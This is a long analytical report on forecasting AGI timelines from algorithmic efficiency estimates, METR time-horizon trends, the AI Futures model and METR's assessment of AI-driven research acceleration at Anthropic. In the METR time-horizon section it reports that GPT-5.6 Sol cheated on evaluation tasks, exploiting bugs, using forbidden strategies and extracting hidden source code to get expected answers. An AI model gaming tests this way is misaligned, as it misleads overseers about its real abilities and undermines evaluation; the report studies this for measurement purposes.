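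A forecaster who multiplies compute growth by a fixed rate of efficiency growth assumes that efficiency would keep growing at that rate even if compute did not. If compute grew only 1.5x a year, as 80,000 Hours thinks possible from around 2029, the 63% would shrink to about 15%, because 1.5^0.35 ≈ 1.15. Effective compute would then grow more slowly, both because developers were adding less hardware and because their existing ideas were gaining value more slowly.

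Small experiments can make an idea look better or worse than it is. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale. Even when such an idea is public, only a developer who can afford large experiments will find out whether it works, and the developer can keep the result private.

The evidence for scale-dependence comes from very small models. The LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the estimate for 2023 extends the measured trend by about five orders of magnitude. The two ideas still account for most of the gain when Gundlach and colleagues change the difference between the exponents by 25% in either direction. But researchers have much more experience training large Transformers than large LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap.

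Ho and colleagues had looked for this effect in data on released models and judged it negligible. Their method was not well suited to finding it, because newer models in such data also tend to be larger, which makes the effect of time hard to separate from the effect of compute. An experimenter can vary one and hold the other fixed, so the experiments are better evidence on this point even though they are small.

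### Estimates from released models

Anson Ho, who led the regression study that gave roughly 3x a year, has since described a serious weakness in it for Epoch AI. He says his model implicitly treated every laboratory as having equally good methods and data at any given date, which is clearly false. Parker Whitfill argued that this could bias the rate in either direction and that true progress might be as much as nine times slower. The 95% interval, recalculated with newer data, is 1.5x to 64x a year.

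In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and others first combine results from 38 tests to give each of 179 models a single ability score, S. They relate it to training compute, F, by

S = k ln F + b

where k is how much ability a model gains from more compute and b is the quality of its methods and data. To estimate k they need models that differ in size but share a recipe, and they found enough data in only three families, all versions of Meta's Llama with four models each. The average k is 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the yearly gain in efficiency is

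e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6.

The estimate depends heavily on those twelve Llama models. It is 4x a year using only the Llama 2 family and 20x using only Llama 3.1. The full range is 1x (no progress) to 50x. Following the most efficient models instead of the most capable ones raises the central estimate to 9x. The calculation also assumes that efficiency gains are the same at every scale. According to the paper, there was not enough data to test this assumption.

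The highest estimates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a paper from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that covers 2023 to 2025. For each of a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks, the paper fits a line through the models that reached that score with less training compute than any earlier model. The compute needed falls 16x a year on the median line and about 60x a year on a weighted average of the lines. The author's forecast for the following year was 20x, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x.

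In the full table in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, one line falls about 2x a year and another nearly 30,000x. The 2x line rests on two models released five weeks apart. A reader suspected that two models with unusually wasteful training, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, were producing the high result. When the author removed both, the average fell to 44x and the median stayed at 16x, and the reader withdrew the claim. Despite distrusting the method, the same reader predicted that the compute needed for one particular score would fall about 13-fold over the next year, well above 3x.

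### Why the estimates differ

| Source | Design | What it covers | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Experiment | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7x |
| Patel and Han | Experiment | Small language models, 2019–2025 | 1.6x |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Experiment, extrapolated to large models | Language models, 2012–2023 | 2.1x |
| Ho and colleagues | Regression | Language models before any later training, 2012–2023 | 3x |
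| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Regression | The most capable language models | 6x |
| MIRI | Lines through the most efficient models | Catching up with earlier models, 2023–2025 | 16x to 60x |

Unlike the others, MIRI measured catch-up progress, which is the fall in compute needed to repeat what somebody has already done. Developers who come second know that the goal is reachable, and they can use the first model to help train their own, which is called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of an earlier model, BERT, with 3% of the compute. But nobody could have trained DistilBERT without first training BERT. Someone forecasting the first AGI needs the rate at which methods improve at the frontier, so 60x a year would be the wrong number to use even if it measured catch-up progress exactly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excludes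 distilled models for a similar reason.

The studies also test different abilities. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, while the later regressions use benchmarks. Developers choose training data to improve benchmark scores, and they train models further after the main run, as with the training on chains of reasoning used for o1. Epoch AI reports an estimate that early reasoning models improved on some tests by as much as they would have with about 10x more compute. Benchmark scores reflect such gains, but they also rise when developers prepare models for the kinds of questions on the test without making them more useful.

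Ho's best guess, allowing for all of this, is 10x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. He says this guess might change from day to day. One reason he gives to doubt it is that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years apart, don't look different enough in design. At 10x a year, DeepSeek-V3's methods would be a million times more efficient than GPT-2's. At 3x a year, the factor would be about 700.

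The effect on a forecast date is smaller than these ranges suggest. If AGI needs five more orders of magnitude of effective compute and physical compute grows 4x a year, the wait is 6.3 years if algorithmic efficiency grows 1.57x a year, 4.6 years at 3x, 3.6 years at 6x and 3.1 years at 10x. A sixfold difference in the rate of efficiency growth therefore changes the date by about three years, though this gap would grow in proportion to the number of orders of magnitude needed.

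### What the gains consist of

Steven Byrnes argues that the usual yearly rates of algorithmic progress combine several kinds of improvement that behave differently. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he estimates that changes to the core learning method since 2018, apart from the Transformer itself, have improved compute efficiency by less than 10x in total, or about 30% a year. Other advances let models handle longer texts, which he doesn't know how to quantify. Engineers also adapt their software to each new generation of chips, but those gains stop once the software uses a chip's full capacity. Better data also brings gains. Methods such as training on chains of reasoning give models new abilities, which he thinks are poorly described as savings in compute.

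Byrnes also doubts Amodei's guess that algorithmic progress is 4x a year. When a company buys more chips, the chips spend more time waiting for one another, and engineers work hard to restore their efficiency. If Amodei counts that work as algorithmic progress, anyone who also counts the extra chips counts the same gain twice. Byrnes admits that he has never trained a language model and that Amodei knows far more about it than he does.

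To check his account, Byrnes considers nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it cost $73, against about $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier. He suggests that the 600-fold saving could consist of

6 × 5 × 2.5 × 8 = 600

for cheaper hardware, better learning methods, software tuning and better data respectively. He chose these factors to give the right total, so the example shows only that his account is possible. But Patel and Han's later experiment gave a similar result, with 12x from data and 3.7x from model design.

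Beren Millidge had argued earlier, in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), that most algorithmic progress came from better data. He acknowledged that new algorithms had recently begun to contribute more, citing reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers. But he thought reinforcement learning's success also depended partly on data. The method has nothing to reward unless the model sometimes succeeds by itself, and earlier training on better data had made models good enough to do so.

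If data accounts for most of the gain, a company's unpublished advantage may be something such as a large collection of expert-written answers, rather than an insight. A rival could not reproduce that collection just by having the same idea, and a forecaster would not learn its value by guessing how the company's algorithms work.

### Looking for secret sauce

None of the regressions described so far separates what one company knows from what the whole field knows. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, try to do this with data on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Their measure of ability is MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. They fit the equation

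log-odds of score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

where the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the share of correct answers divided by the share of wrong ones, after a correction for guessing. The period effect covers improvements shared by the whole field. The developer effect is how much better a company's models do than their compute and date would predict, and the remainder is whatever is peculiar to one model.

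Ten times more compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, which gives a way to express every other effect as an amount of compute. For example, Mertens and colleagues estimate that shared progress between the first period and the last was worth 7.5x more compute. Since log₁₀ 7.5 ≈ 0.875, this equals

0.79 × 0.875 ≈ 0.69

in log-odds. That doubles the odds of a correct answer, so it would raise a score of 50% to about 67%.

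The 7.5x gain between the two periods averages about 3.5x a year, close to the estimate by Ho and colleagues, but progress was uneven. The period effect is 0.70 for the nine months from October 2023 and 0.69 for the nine months after that, so the regression shows no further shared progress between them. The margins of error are wide enough that there could have been some, but this is a weak basis for any yearly rate.

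Compute efficiency also differs between companies. DeepSeek's models used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as those of small developers, and Microsoft's and Nvidia's models about 61 times as efficiently. Efficiency varies almost as much among models from a single company. After adjusting for date and developer, a model at the 90th percentile is 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the variation in scores, company differences explain 14–18%, and 47% is specific to individual models.

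At the frontier, compute matters much more. The best model in the first period, Llama 2 70B, scored 30.2%, and the best in the last, GPT-4.5, scored 84.6%, a rise of 2.5 in log-odds. Extra compute added 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the difference between the two companies 0.3. These gains were partly offset by a loss of 1.3, because GPT-4.5 did worse than the equation predicts for an OpenAI model of its size. Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier and that proprietary methods do more to make small models efficient than to advance the frontier.

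The 80–90% figure depends on the level of compute from which one starts counting. It is based on 77% for Llama 2 70B and 88% for GPT-4.5, and the published coefficients reproduce both if one starts at about 10¹⁸ FLOP. Starting at 10²² FLOP would reduce them to roughly 52% and 81%. The breakdown of the rise in log-odds does not depend on the starting point, and compute has the largest role there too.

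A high developer effect doesn't show that a company has an unpublished idea, either. Mertens and colleagues count teacher models and good datasets as secret sauce, which is reasonable for their purpose, but both can raise a developer effect without a secret algorithm. Microsoft's Phi models, for example, which Epoch AI cites to show what synthetic data can do, learned partly from text that other models had written. The usual figure for a model's compute doesn't include compute used for the models that wrote such text, so a model trained this way looks more efficient than it is.

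The regression provides very little information about the companies that matter most to an AGI forecast. Its central estimates imply that OpenAI used compute about 10 times as efficiently as small developers, Anthropic 9 times and xAI 13 times, but none of these estimates is statistically distinguishable from no advantage. With the compute coefficient held fixed, a rough 95% range for OpenAI runs from 0.2x to more than 500x.

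### Errors in the compute figures

These ranges don't include errors in the compute data. Companies with proprietary models rarely publish how much compute they use, so Mertens and colleagues took outside estimates for 16 models from the website LifeArchitect.ai and describe them as very uncertain. Their figure for GPT-4.5 is about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A reader commenting on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates about 2 × 10²⁶, a twentieth of that. If the lower figure is right and the coefficients stay the same, compute accounts for 1.9 of the rise in log-odds instead of 2.9, but is still the largest factor. Most of GPT-4.5's apparent inefficiency would also disappear.

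Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without the 16 doubtful models and again found that compute mattered most. With those models removed, the best model in the last period is DeepSeek V3. Extra compute accounts for 1.5 of its improvement over Llama 2 70B, and shared progress for 0.7. This result assumes that V3's training compute was 10^25.8 (about 6 × 10²⁵) FLOP. But an Epoch AI estimate cited in the discussion of MIRI's post is only 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for V3.2-Exp, a later model in the same series.

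The difference probably comes from the formula Mertens and colleagues use for compute, which multiplies a model's parameters by the amount of training text and then by six. DeepSeek V3 is a mixture of experts that uses only a small part of its network on each piece of text, so counting all its parameters would greatly overstate its compute. With the lower figure and the same coefficients, extra compute would account for only about 0.5 of the improvement, less than shared progress. DeepSeek's low developer effect of 2.3x may partly reflect the same mistake. A full correction would require refitting the equation, but the check supports the main result less than it first seems to.

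The study also excludes reasoning models, because training compute doesn't include the extra computation these models use when answering. This makes sense for a study of training, but it leaves out o1, the best-known example of a withheld insight from the period. When Mertens and colleagues added ten reasoning models, progress at the frontier depended less on compute, though compute was still the largest factor.

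### How a withheld insight would show up

Despite these problems, the equation helps show what outsiders could detect. Suppose a company has a secret method that achieves the same performance with a third of the compute, and uses it in a released model. The model scores higher than its compute predicts. The gain appears in the remainder if only that model uses the method, in the developer effect if all the company's models use it, and in the period effect once every company has it. The analyst doesn't need to know what the method is in any of these cases. A forecaster who extrapolates efficiency from released models therefore already includes the effects of many past secrets, and assumes that new ones will arrive at a similar rate.

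Detecting a single secret method is much harder. A threefold gain adds about 0.38 to the log-odds. If the 41-fold spread within companies follows a bell curve, its standard deviation is about 0.50, so the gain is smaller than the ordinary difference between two models from the same company. A method would have to produce about an 18-fold gain for one model to stand out by two standard deviations. If the company used the method in nine models, averaging them would reduce the noise to a third, and a threefold gain would just become detectable. These estimates require accurate compute figures, since overestimating a model's compute by a factor of three would completely hide a threefold gain.

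One possible example of unpublished algorithmic progress is Gopher, a language model that DeepMind trained in 2021. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a reply to Byrnes that a language model largely drafted and its human author revised, compares Gopher with two families of open models from 2023. Gopher reached the same score on a test of common sense with about a tenth of the compute, and DeepMind's paper does not clearly explain why. The reply treats this as evidence of better algorithms. Byrnes answered that the data could equally explain the result, since DeepMind had about twenty times more text from books. Outsiders could see the advantage but could not tell whether it came from an algorithmic insight, and they could make the comparison only after others had trained similar models two years later.

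Some insights would hardly affect the measurements. A method that let a model keep learning on the job might be essential for AGI and barely change its score on multiple-choice questions. Even the choice between two written tests changes the results considerably. When Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis with a mathematics test, their estimate of the gain from shared progress rose from 7.5x to 11x, and the spread within companies rose from 41x to 186x.

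A secret method that a company has used only in unreleased models does not affect the rate of progress measured from these data, however valuable the method is. For example, a regression on models released before the autumn of 2024 could not have reflected the effect of the method behind o1, even if OpenAI had been using it internally for months.

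## Extrapolation from measured AI abilities

Some forecasters leave out the inputs and extrapolate from abilities alone. They plot what the best released models can do against the date, extend the line, and see when it reaches the level they think AGI requires. Each point already reflects the effect of any unpublished ideas in the model, so the forecaster doesn't need to identify those ideas or know K(t).

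Extrapolation works only if new insights keep coming at the old rate and developers keep putting them into models that outsiders can test. The forecaster also has to decide what level of ability counts as AGI, which nobody has measured.

### METR's time horizon

The trend forecasters use most comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) proposed rating a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, where length means the time a skilled person would take. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes.

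METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR has more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the answers. For most of the tasks, METR pays professionals to do the work and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a logistic curve, which one can write as

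p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. If h is 16 hours and β is 1, the odds of success on a four-hour task are 16/4, or four to one, which is an 80% chance. On a 64-hour task the chance is 20%. For a 99% chance, the task would have to take a person less than ten minutes. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

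A model can consistently succeed at some tasks near its 50% horizon and consistently fail at others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from METR's contractors, who have about five years of relevant experience but have never seen the project before. A two-hour task is therefore one that a new employee could do in two hours, and someone who already knew the code would be faster.

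### How fast the horizon doubles

METR's 2025 paper found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months (207 days) since 2019, and might have been growing faster since 2024. METR's January 2026 results, from a larger set of tasks, gave a doubling time of 89 days for models released since 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the update, puts the recent doubling time at about 3.5 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. Later estimates are mostly close to four months. Poleg, who charts METR's results file, gives 129 days since 2023 and 188 days for the whole period. These figures cover different models and dates, and in March 2026 METR corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements.

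The wait for any target is the doubling time multiplied by log₂(target/current horizon). A working month is about 167 hours, so a model with a 16-hour horizon is log₂(167/16) ≈ 3.4 doublings away from month-long tasks:

| Doubling time | Wait from 16 to 167 hours | Date, starting from April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | About 300 days | Early 2027 |
| 4 months | About 410 days | Mid-2027 |
| 207 days | About 700 days | Early 2028 |

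The choice of trend matters more for distant targets. A working year of 2,000 hours is seven doublings away, which takes 1.7 years at the fastest rate and four years at the slowest.

This example starts at the limit of what METR considers reliable. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it also added a notice that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. If a model solves nearly all the long tasks, there is little data to show whether its horizon is 20 hours or 200.

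OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was hard to measure for another reason, which is that it cheated by exploiting bugs or using forbidden strategies. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR (2026) detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model tested with the same software. The time horizon METR would report for Sol depends heavily on how it counts these attempts.

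*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes an update that METR released in November 2026. The update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and some abilities are still growing exponentially. A year earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo had worried that METR would more or less give up measuring horizons by 2027, because building longer tasks and timing people on them costs so much more.

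### What a new insight does to the slope

The faster growth since 2024 shows how a withheld insight can make this kind of forecast wrong. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Kokotajlo suggests that the trend steepened because companies began to do far more reinforcement learning, the kind of training behind o1. A forecast that extended the seven-month doubling trend from the start of 2024 would have been too low two years later, by a factor of more than five if the true doubling time was four months and about 25 if it was 89 days.

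Such a change also takes time to detect. Six months after the doubling time drops from 207 to 89 days, the horizon is only 2.2 times what the old trend predicted, which an observer could easily attribute to one unusually good model. METR's original report noted a possible speed-up, but according to *METR Time Horizons*, only six data points supported it. The January 2026 update confirmed the faster trend more than a year after o1 came out.

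The new slope might not last. Kokotajlo expected growth to return towards its long-run rate once reinforcement learning takes up most of the training compute, because companies could then no longer expand it faster than training compute as a whole. If he is right, the insight produced a few years of catch-up growth, and forecasters who extrapolate that growth indefinitely will predict too early a date. He also considered assigning a yearly probability that a new paradigm changes the slope. That would be another hazard model, and forecasters would have to estimate its rate from very few examples.

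### A second series

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, much as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* does. Epoch AI found that the best score had grown by about 15 points a year since April 2024, roughly 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about eight points a year.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives a rule of thumb that about five points on the index correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% time horizon. By this rule, a gain of fifteen points a year would mean a doubling every four months, and eight points a year would mean a doubling every seven and a half months. Both are close to METR's results. But the rule comes from the same models that METR tested, so the agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between two independent measurements would be.

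The forum essay *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* questions whether either series can show acceleration. It argues that a benchmark can rank models, but equal increases in score may not be equal increases in ability. Stretching part of the vertical axis could therefore make steady progress look like acceleration. METR's measure is somewhat less vulnerable to this problem because its unit, an hour of human work, has a meaning outside the test.

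In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used 228 tasks and 26 models to check how well the time a task takes humans tracks its difficulty for AI. Difficulty rises almost linearly with the logarithm of human time over most of the range, but it barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models passed through the flat range at about the time the trend seemed to steepen, so some of the early acceleration may be an artifact of measuring ability in human time. This can't explain fast growth in horizons beyond 30 minutes.

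*How to game the METR plot* makes the related complaint that once METR assumes a logistic shape, a new model that solves just one more task is almost certain to continue the exponential trend, and that METR tends to add models it expects to advance the frontier. In METR's comparison, an exponential fit the results up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. METR rejects an S-shaped curve because it has seen no slowdown, and without one, small changes in the data would greatly change the estimated ceiling.

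### If the growth of compute slows

A trend plotted against the calendar also assumes that companies will keep adding compute as quickly as before. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, work out what happens if they don't. They let the horizon Y depend on effective compute, A × C, where C is training compute and A is the efficiency of the methods. Efficiency improves according to

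dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

where E is the compute that developers spend on experiments. (This β is unrelated to the one in METR's curve.) Since β is positive, each further percentage gain takes more experiments than the last. If E grows at a steady rate, A settles into growing at λ/β times that rate. When training and experiment compute both grow at rate g, the result is

growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

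where γ is the percentage rise in the horizon from 1% more training compute with the methods held fixed. The horizon and compute both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, so γ must have been constant too. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

To test this, Whitfill and his co-authors looked at two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Each family contains models of different sizes built by the same method. On logarithmic scales, the horizon rose with compute in nearly a straight line, and the slopes were similar in both families. The horizon levelled off somewhat among the largest models, and the researchers don't consider the test decisive. The same data imply that algorithmic efficiency grows 3.5x a year, with a 95% interval from about 2x to 37x.

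They then applied the equation to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. A 50% horizon of one month arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and an 80% horizon of one month arrives seven years later than on the simple trend. If the levelling-off in the largest models is real, the delays are longer. 80,000 Hours thinks there could be a harsher slowdown, from 4x a year to 1.5x. Since log 1.5/log 4 ≈ 0.29, a 207-day doubling time would stretch to about 710 days, and the horizon would take more than six and a half years to grow from 16 to 167 hours.

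The equation for A has no term for researchers because Whitfill and colleagues assume that experiment compute is the bottleneck. They state that this assumption excludes a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster without more chips, so their forecast holds only until such a process starts. Adding a term for human researchers makes little difference, since halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by 45% instead of 50%.

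In this model, an unexpected insight raises efficiency (A) immediately, but a higher A makes further gains harder, so efficiency gradually returns to the path that experiment compute would have produced anyway. The model can therefore explain a temporary jump from one discovery, but not a lasting change in slope. If the horizon has doubled twice as fast since 2024 without a matching rise in compute growth, one of the two constant rates in the derivation no longer holds.

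### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Kokotajlo, puts the researchers back in. Its December 2025 model estimates when a company will have an automated coder, an AI that can replace its entire coding staff, and then a superhuman AI researcher, which makes its human researchers obsolete as well. The central equations, as a commenter summarised them after talking to the modellers, are

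research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

dS/dt = S^(1−β) × research effort

where S is software efficiency. Research taste is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. Throughput depends on coding labour and experiment compute, and a shortage of either holds back the other. A hundred times as much coding labour counts as only ten times as much speed, because people and programs working in parallel get in each other's way. Multiplying S by training compute gives effective compute, which determines how much coding AI can do and how good its taste is. Better AI thus feeds back into research effort.

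How much this feedback adds depends on numbers that nobody has measured well. One is how much faster research would go with unlimited coding labour and the same compute, which has a 90% interval of 2x to 201x. Another is how quickly AI taste improves, which the modellers estimated from how fast AI had passed through the human range on other measures.

For the feedback to sustain itself, research taste has to improve faster than ideas become harder to find. With Eli Lifland's median settings it doesn't, and once AI does all the research, each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the one before if taste were the only thing improving. In 38% of his simulations, though, the doublings get shorter. For example, if the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 70% as long as the last, all the doublings fit into 6/(1 − 0.7) = 20 months, at least until the software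 reaches some physical limit.

### Choosing where the trend should end

The modellers use METR's trend only to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder needs. They convert the time horizon's growth over time into growth per unit of effective compute, then extend it to the horizon at which they judge an AI could replace the coding staff. A commenter objected that 80% horizons of 3 or 125 years were both "complete overkill" for automating most coding. One reply was that a very long horizon allows for tacit knowledge, which METR's self-contained tasks don't require. Kokotajlo agreed that 125 years was too long and had set his own figure lower.

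The importance of this choice depends on the shape of the curve. The AI Futures Project prefers a superexponential trend, in which each doubling takes less time than the last. It reasons that some future AI will outperform people on tasks of any length, so the horizon must eventually become infinite, which an exponential never does. Naam puts Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at four hours. Starting there, with a first doubling of four months, the waits are:

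| Later doublings | Until a 3-year horizon | Until a 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Also take four months | 3.5 years | 5.3 years |
| Each take 10% less time than the last | 2.2 years | 2.7 years |

The disagreement over the requirement shifts the forecast by almost two years on an exponential trend but only about six months on the superexponential one. However, the superexponential forecast also depends on the 10% figure, which is hard to estimate from a short series. In Kokotajlo's version of the full model, switching to an exponential trend moved the forecast for the automated coder from 2029 to 2034, or to 2030 with the recent four-month doubling time.

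### How the medians moved

In April 2025, the group published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. The accompanying model gave medians of 2027 to 2028 for a superhuman coder, a slightly more demanding milestone than the automated coder. The December 2025 model gave about 2032 with Lifland's settings.

Very little of this shift came from new observations. Comparing the two models at their median settings, the group attributed about two years of a five-year delay to a smaller effect from early automation. The old model had left out diminishing returns to software research, and a bug made it overestimate how much the systems built on the way to a superhuman coder would speed up research. Slower growth in compute and staff added another year, as did including experiment compute. Updated parameters, mostly for the horizon trend, added the remaining year.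 Lifland had set his personal median at 2030, later than the old model's, to allow for mistakes he hadn't found, which turned out to be sensible.

Kokotajlo's medians in December 2025 were 2030 for the automated coder and 2031 for the superhuman researcher. He said that private information, which readers could not evaluate, had pushed him towards earlier dates. By November 2026 he thought the intelligence explosion would happen in 2027 after all, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The AI Futures Project's new forecast puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 above 50%, while the blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts it not far below 50%.

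### Evidence of feedback at Anthropic

Much of this change followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR staff spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up the company's research. They used Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports their main result, that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, which implies that without AI the pace would have been perhaps 1.2 times the old one.

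Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4x when other companies' models are included. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. METR's finding about training compute doesn't settle that dispute, because companies also use compute for experiments, which drive algorithmic progress in Whitfill and colleagues' equation.

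Even a true doubling of research speed doesn't show that the feedback will sustain itself, because better tools could double the pace only once. For the pace to keep rising, each new model has to speed up research more than the increasing difficulty of the problems slows it down. METR saw no bottleneck likely to stop further acceleration in the coming year, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

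The assessment also exposed a weakness in trends drawn from public models. Rodriguez says in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the data included three internal models better than any Anthropic had released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi argues that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. He thinks this interpretation fails once the internal models are included.

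If a company always released its models six months after training them, the public trend would lag the internal one by six months. With horizons doubling every four months, the best internal horizon would be 2.8 times the best public one, but both would grow at the same rate, so a forecaster could correct for the delay. If the delay grew, the public trend would flatten even though internal progress continued at the same pace, and a forecaster could mistake the longer delays for a slowdown.

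### Benchmark hours and working hours

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises METR's benchmark for using unrealistic tasks. METR partly agrees. Its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, and models do much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it.

Naam tries to measure the gap with data from inside AI companies. He finds that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after adjusting for faulty tasks and tools, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Horizons extrapolated from the Epoch index are 41 times longer than the Google figure and 33 times longer than the OpenAI figure. If horizons double every four months, a constant 33-fold gap would delay the forecast by about 20 months. But Naam also argues that the real horizon is growing much more slowly than the benchmark trend, in which case the delay keeps increasing.

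OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives success rates that allow a rough check. Fitting METR's type of curve to them, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical lengths of the two groups of tasks, gives the last two rows:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
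| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to METR's trend, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. The agents got much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable at short ones, so both sides could be right about the same data. The 80% figures are less certain because they extend the curve well below two hours, although the October figure matches Naam's. Researchers may also have given the agents harder work as the agents improved, which would hide some progress.

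Task length explains only part of a task's difficulty. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve its models.

### Abilities the tests leave out

METR's November update tested models on some tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful, Newsroom America reports. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning and automated benchmarks both work best when a program can check the answer. The trend in measured abilities may therefore reflect the abilities that current training improves most, and be weak evidence of how well models can choose a research direction.

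An undiscovered insight could cause the largest forecast error here. If AGI needs a way to keep learning on the job, and the tests consist of self-contained tasks, the measured trend can keep rising as predicted without any progress toward that ability. Forecasters would not see the problem in the data until the horizon reached the chosen requirement and human coders were still needed.

Kokotajlo names continual learning and learning from little data as the two most plausible limits of current methods. But he has seen AI overcome many supposed limits in the past ten years, and he doubts that AI research needs either ability. Companies could regularly update a model's weights or pool what thousands of copies learn. He expects that once AI had sped up research in this way, it would soon find the missing paradigms too. His argument depends on current methods producing good enough research taste.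 One commenter interpreted existing studies as showing that models from about a year earlier were nearly as good as a PhD student at judging research ideas, but METR's failed evaluation designs suggest otherwise.

A forecaster can allow for a missing ability without knowing what it is. Suppose that at the end of 2026 someone expects the trend to reach the requirement in 2030, but sees a 30% chance that AGI also needs an insight the tests don't reflect. If researchers have a 5% chance of finding that insight each year, the probability of AGI by the end of 2030 is 0.70 + 0.30 × (1 − 0.95⁴), or about 76%. The median stays at 2030, but the date by which AGI is 90% likely moves to about 2048.

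## What AI companies disclose, withhold and lose to competitors

Trends based on public test results leave out untested abilities and unreleased models, and outsiders depend on the companies for information about both. The companies publish a good deal about what their models can do but little about how they built them. Outsiders have mostly learned of withheld insights from leaks, or from rivals who worked out something similar and published it.

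### What the companies publish

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclosed about their main models as of May 2025. Companies earned one point for each item they disclosed from a list of 100, such as the amount of compute in the final training run. The average score was about 41, down from 58 a year earlier.

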